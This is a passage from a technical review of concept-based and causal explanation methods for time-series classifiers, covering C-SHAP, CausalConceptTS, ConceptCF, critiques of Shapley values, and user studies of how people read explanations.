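Interaction measures partly solve this problem. The joint effect of the two concepts is the payoff with both, minus the payoff with each alone, plus the payoff with neither, or 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2. An analyst can then report +1 for the trend alone, +1 for the cycle alone and −2 for their joint effect. Each concept's Shapley value is its own effect plus half of the joint effect, or 1 − 1 = 0.

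With three or more concepts, the usual interaction measure can also cancel to zero, because it averages a pair's joint effect over coalitions of the other concepts. Suppose there are three concepts and the payoff is 1 when an odd number of them are present and 0 otherwise. Any two have a joint effect of −2 without the third and +2 with it. The average is zero, even though adding any concept to any coalition changes the payoff.

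A simpler check is to average the absolute values of a concept's marginal contributions. In the alarm example, this average is 1 for both concepts. This check requires no extra model runs, because C-SHAP already evaluates every coalition, but the averages no longer add up to the prediction. The analyst should take the absolute values separately for each background sample, since effects can also cancel between samples.

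Features with equal scores can also differ in how much the output changes when they are removed. Sivill and Flach give the example of a model that returns X₁ + 2X₂X₃, where all three features equal 1 and have independent background values that average 0. Each feature scores 1, but setting X₂ to 0 lowers the output by 2, while setting X₁ to 0 lowers it by only 1. Their method avoids this by giving X₂ and X₃ a joint score of 2. For the alarm, it would give the trend and the cycle a joint score of 0, but the grouping would still show that they interact.

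### Causes in the world

C-SHAP measures a causal effect on the model's prediction, because the analyst changes the input and observes how the model responds. It does not identify what causes the outcome being predicted. In the engine data, wear changes the pressure and also shortens the engine's life. If a technician adjusted the sensor so that the recorded pressure stayed level, the predicted life might rise, but the engine would wear out just as fast.

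Goyal and colleagues define a causal effect of this limited kind for images. The causal concept effect of a concept C is

E[ f(I) | do(C = 1) ] − E[ f(I) | do(C = 0) ]

where E is an average over images and f(I) is the classifier's output for image I. The expression do(C = 1) means that someone adds the concept to the image and leaves the other concepts as they are. For example, a classifier may give pictures with cars a higher probability of containing a bicycle simply because the two often appear together. Editing out the cars shows whether they affect the output.

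For the coloured bars, Goyal and colleagues could make such edits exactly. They compared the true effect of colour with TCAV and with the plain difference between the average outputs for bars of the two colours:

| Horizontal bars that are red | Vertical bars that are red | True effect | Plain difference | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
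| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the first row, a perfect classifier that ignored colour would still produce a plain difference of about 0.20, because 60 percent of the red bars and 40 percent of the green ones are horizontal. TCAV scores are on a different scale, where 0.5 means no effect, but a reader would still wrongly conclude from a score of 0.76 that colour matters.

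C-SHAP's interventional masking similarly protects against this error, because it swaps one component regardless of which others usually accompany it. Both methods assume that a concept can change while the others stay the same. Goyal and colleagues note that this assumption fails when concepts exclude each other.

Most concepts are harder to edit than the colour of a bar. For these, Goyal and colleagues trained a generative network to produce pairs of images that differ only in the concept. With these pairs, they estimated an effect of 0.59 for the dataset in the last row, where the true effect is 0.58. A variant that altered existing images gave an estimate of only 0.30. A generator can also learn the correlations it is supposed to remove, for example by adding cars whenever it draws bicycles.

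### Healthy segments in a patient's recording

*CausalConceptTS* (Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff, 2024) applies this idea to time series. Its concepts are segments, such as the T wave of a heartbeat, rather than properties of the whole series, such as its trend. To explain why a classifier detects a heart attack, it uses diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise. One is trained only on recordings of patients with the condition and another only on healthy recordings. Each generates 40 versions of the segment to fit the rest of the patient's recording, and the classifier evaluates them all.

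The causal score is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the classifier's average output with the patient-type segments to its average output with the healthy ones. If the average probability of a heart attack is 0.8 with patient-type T waves and 0.2 with healthy ones, the score is log₂(0.8/0.2) = 2. The overall score is the average over all recordings with the condition.

Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff compare the causal score with an "associational" score, which compares the model's output for the original recording with its average output when the segment is replaced by ones from a generator trained on both groups. This generator also uses the rest of the recording. If the rest shows signs of a heart attack, the generator will probably produce a patient-type T wave, so the replacement changes the output little. An output of 0.80 for the original and an average of 0.85 for the replacements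 would give an associational score of −0.09, even though the causal score for the same T wave could be clearly positive.

Causal and associational scores sometimes had opposite signs. For heart attacks affecting the lower wall of the heart, the T wave in one of the 12 leads had a significantly positive causal score and a significantly negative associational one. In a model that predicts drought from six months of weather data, precipitation had the highest positive causal score, but its associational score was negative for several segments.

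Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff favour the causal scores because they agree better with published findings on drought, heart attacks and, in their third application, schizophrenia. This is weak evidence, because those findings are about the weather and the diseases, not the classifiers. They cite research showing that precipitation helps to predict drought, but a useful predictor can have a score of either sign.

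The scores differ mainly because they use different comparison groups. The first compares the patient's segment with healthy segments, while the second compares it with segments that fit the rest of the recording. Calling only the first score causal may also overstate what it shows. If the healthy people in the data are younger on average, the generator trained on them may produce younger-looking T waves, and the score will then include the classifier's response to age.

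Even with a perfect generator, the method would show only what affects the classifier, not what causes the disease. In Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff's model of the data, the disease causes the shape of the signal. Their method also keeps the segment boundaries fixed, which they note is a problem for conditions that widen the QRS complex.

### Changing the decision

A concept can have a positive score even when more of it would lower the output, so the score can mislead someone who wants to change an unwelcome prediction. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* with a model that returns 2 − (x − 1)², where x has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 in the population. A person with x = 1 gets an output of 2. The average output across the population is 0, so x scores 2. Because the score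 is positive and x is above average, the person might try to raise x further, but the output is already at its maximum, and raising x to 1.5 would lower it to 1.75.

A concept's score can differ even from the effect of removing the concept entirely. In the first power-line example, the trend scored 5/6, but removing it from the complete series would lower the overload by 2 megawatts. Removing the residual would lower it by 1 megawatt, three times the residual's score. The scores are smaller because they also average over coalitions where other concepts are already missing.

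A counterfactual explanation answers the question directly by finding an altered input that changes the prediction. *ConceptCF* (Jutte, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) searches for such inputs by changing concepts, which are frequency bands, wavelet components or the decomposition for lay users. For one recording that a model classified as walking, the method found that lowering the scale and shifting the bias would change the prediction to sitting.

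ConceptCF uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and combines candidate solutions and keeps the best ones. It starts from the most similar training series in another class and creates 50 candidates. It adds random noise to concepts that are single numbers, such as the scale. It replaces concepts that are whole series, such as the low-frequency component, with similar ones from the training data, because noise at each point could turn slow movements into fast ones. Candidates score better if the model is confident in the new class and if they stay close to the original, change few concepts and look plausible. Candidates that leave the prediction unchanged receive a large penalty.

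The search always succeeds as long as the model itself puts the starting series in another class, because the best candidates carry over to the next round. (Anyone who programs the method should replace the minimum in the plausibility formula with a maximum. As printed, it never penalises a candidate for becoming less plausible.)

Jutte and colleagues compared ConceptCF with five other methods on five datasets. It ranked second for confidence and plausibility and tied for first for closeness to the original. On the activity data, its average distance from the original was 0.189, compared with 0.540 for the next best method.

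ConceptCF also shared first place for changing the smallest fraction of the input, but it counts concepts, while the other methods count subsequences or single points. Changing only the scale counts as changing one sixth of the concepts, even though it can alter every point in the series. The results for this measure are also inconsistent. For the dataset of coffee samples, one table gives 0.179 and another gives 0.262 for what appears to be the same version of ConceptCF. The higher figure would put it behind a competing method, which scored 0.237.

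A counterfactual shows that one specific change would alter the prediction, but it doesn't divide the original prediction among the concepts. Many other changes may also alter the prediction, including changes to concepts that the search didn't change.

### Do Shapley values measure importance?

Kumar and colleagues argue more generally that Shapley values are a poor measure of feature importance, partly because conditional and interventional masking both have serious drawbacks. They cite Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), who exploited the weakness of interventional masking by building models that discriminated illegally on real data but behaved differently on the artificial inputs that KernelSHAP creates. The resulting explanations made the models look fair. C-SHAP also relies on artificial inputs, so its explanations could be misleading in the same way if a model could distinguish hybrids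 from real data.

Kumar and colleagues also question additivity, one of the four properties that uniquely determine the Shapley value. They consider it natural for models that add up separate effects but hard to justify for others. Suppose a model multiplies three independent features whose background values average zero. If the features are 1, 2 and 10, the output is 20. The payoff is zero unless all three are present, so each feature scores 20/3 despite their different values. But raising the first feature by 1 would add 20 to the output, whereas raising the third by 1 would add only 2.

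The equal split is arguably reasonable, because replacing any one of the features with its average of zero would remove the whole output. Kumar and colleagues also show that without additivity, a rule could give equal credit to every feature that has any effect, which would be useless even for a linear model. The problem is less severe for C-SHAP's scale concept. Scale multiplies other components, but it is positive for any series that fluctuates, so its background average is not zero.

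Another objection is that people usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another, whereas SHAP compares a prediction with an average that may not match the output for any real case. For example, a classifier that is always nearly certain could average 25 percent for "lying" without giving any recording a probability close to that. Kumar and colleagues discuss a proposal by Merrick and Taly (2019) to choose the reference group explicitly, which C-SHAP users can do by choosing the background samples.

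Averaging over all coalitions can also obscure the explanation people want. Kumar and colleagues describe a beetle whose wings grow longer only at certain temperatures and only if it has at least one of two mutations. People tend to name the temperature as the cause, because it is necessary and neither mutation is necessary on its own. The Shapley value gives some credit to all three, but for a beetle with both mutations, the temperature gets 2/3 and each mutation gets 1/6, so the ranking still matches people's intuition.

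As a remedy, Frye, Feige and Rowat (2019) propose averaging only over orders in which causes join before their effects. This requires knowing which features cause which. For concepts, that will often be unclear, since a trend and a daily cycle may both result from something else, such as the size of a town.

Despite these objections, the scores can still be correct as averages of what happens when an analyst swaps components. The objections count against calling the scores "importance" without explaining what was compared with what. Kumar and colleagues themselves accept Shapley values in narrow settings where the values have a clear interpretation.

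### Which aspect, but not when

A concept score also doesn't show when the concept mattered. If the high-frequency concept has a high score, the vibration that mattered could have occurred at the start of the window, at the end or throughout. An analyst can add a chart of scores for single points or subsequences, which Jutte and colleagues say provide valuable insight into local patterns.

The two charts together still don't show which concept mattered when. In the earlier linear-model example, many different tables would have given the same totals for the two concepts and the three hours, including tables in which the daily cycle lowered the prediction in the first hour instead of raising it.

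For a linear model, the analyst can publish the whole table. For other models, each player could be one concept within one part of the window. But six concepts in four parts make 24 players and almost 17 million coalitions, so the exact calculation would no longer be practical. Replacing the trend in only one part can also create a jump where the old and new trends meet, and the model might react to that jump.

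### Do people understand concept scores?

Jutte and colleagues suggest that concepts may match how people think better than time points do, but they have not tested this with users of C-SHAP or ConceptCF. Menadjiev and colleagues also name a user study as the next step for GRAIL. In the user study for ConceptSHAP, students identified the discovered concepts but did not interpret their scores.

The evidence about heatmaps of time series is better. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, asked 200 people to predict how an AI would classify a series from a chart with highlighted regions. They simulated the data and the AI, so they knew which region determined each classification. Depending on the group, the highlighting overlapped with the correct region by 100, 85, 70 or 55 percent. Participants practised on 20 examples with feedback and then classified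 20 more without it.

Participants predicted the AI's decisions less accurately at 70 and 55 percent overlap than at 100 percent, while the comparison between 85 and 100 percent was inconclusive. Even with perfectly correct highlighting, only some participants predicted the decisions well. Some of those who made accurate predictions described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI used. Participants' ratings of their own understanding matched their accuracy only in the group with perfectly correct explanations.

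A faithful explanation can therefore still leave many people unable to predict what a model will do. A heatmap only shows where to look, so concept scores might help by naming what to look for. But familiar names such as "trend" could also mislead people into assuming that the model does what they expect. Baer and colleagues deliberately chose a task where prior knowledge didn't help, so their results don't show which effect would be stronger.

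Experience with ordinary SHAP charts gives reason for caution. Kumar and colleagues cite a study by Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP showed but still relied on it to decide whether a model was ready for use. They also cite Passi and Jackson (2018), who described managers judging a model useful because its highest-ranked features matched their business intuition.

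Researchers could test this directly by showing some people heatmaps and others concept scores for the same model, then asking both groups to predict its output for new series. They could also ask whether a concept with a score of zero can affect the prediction, since anyone who answers no has misunderstood the chart.
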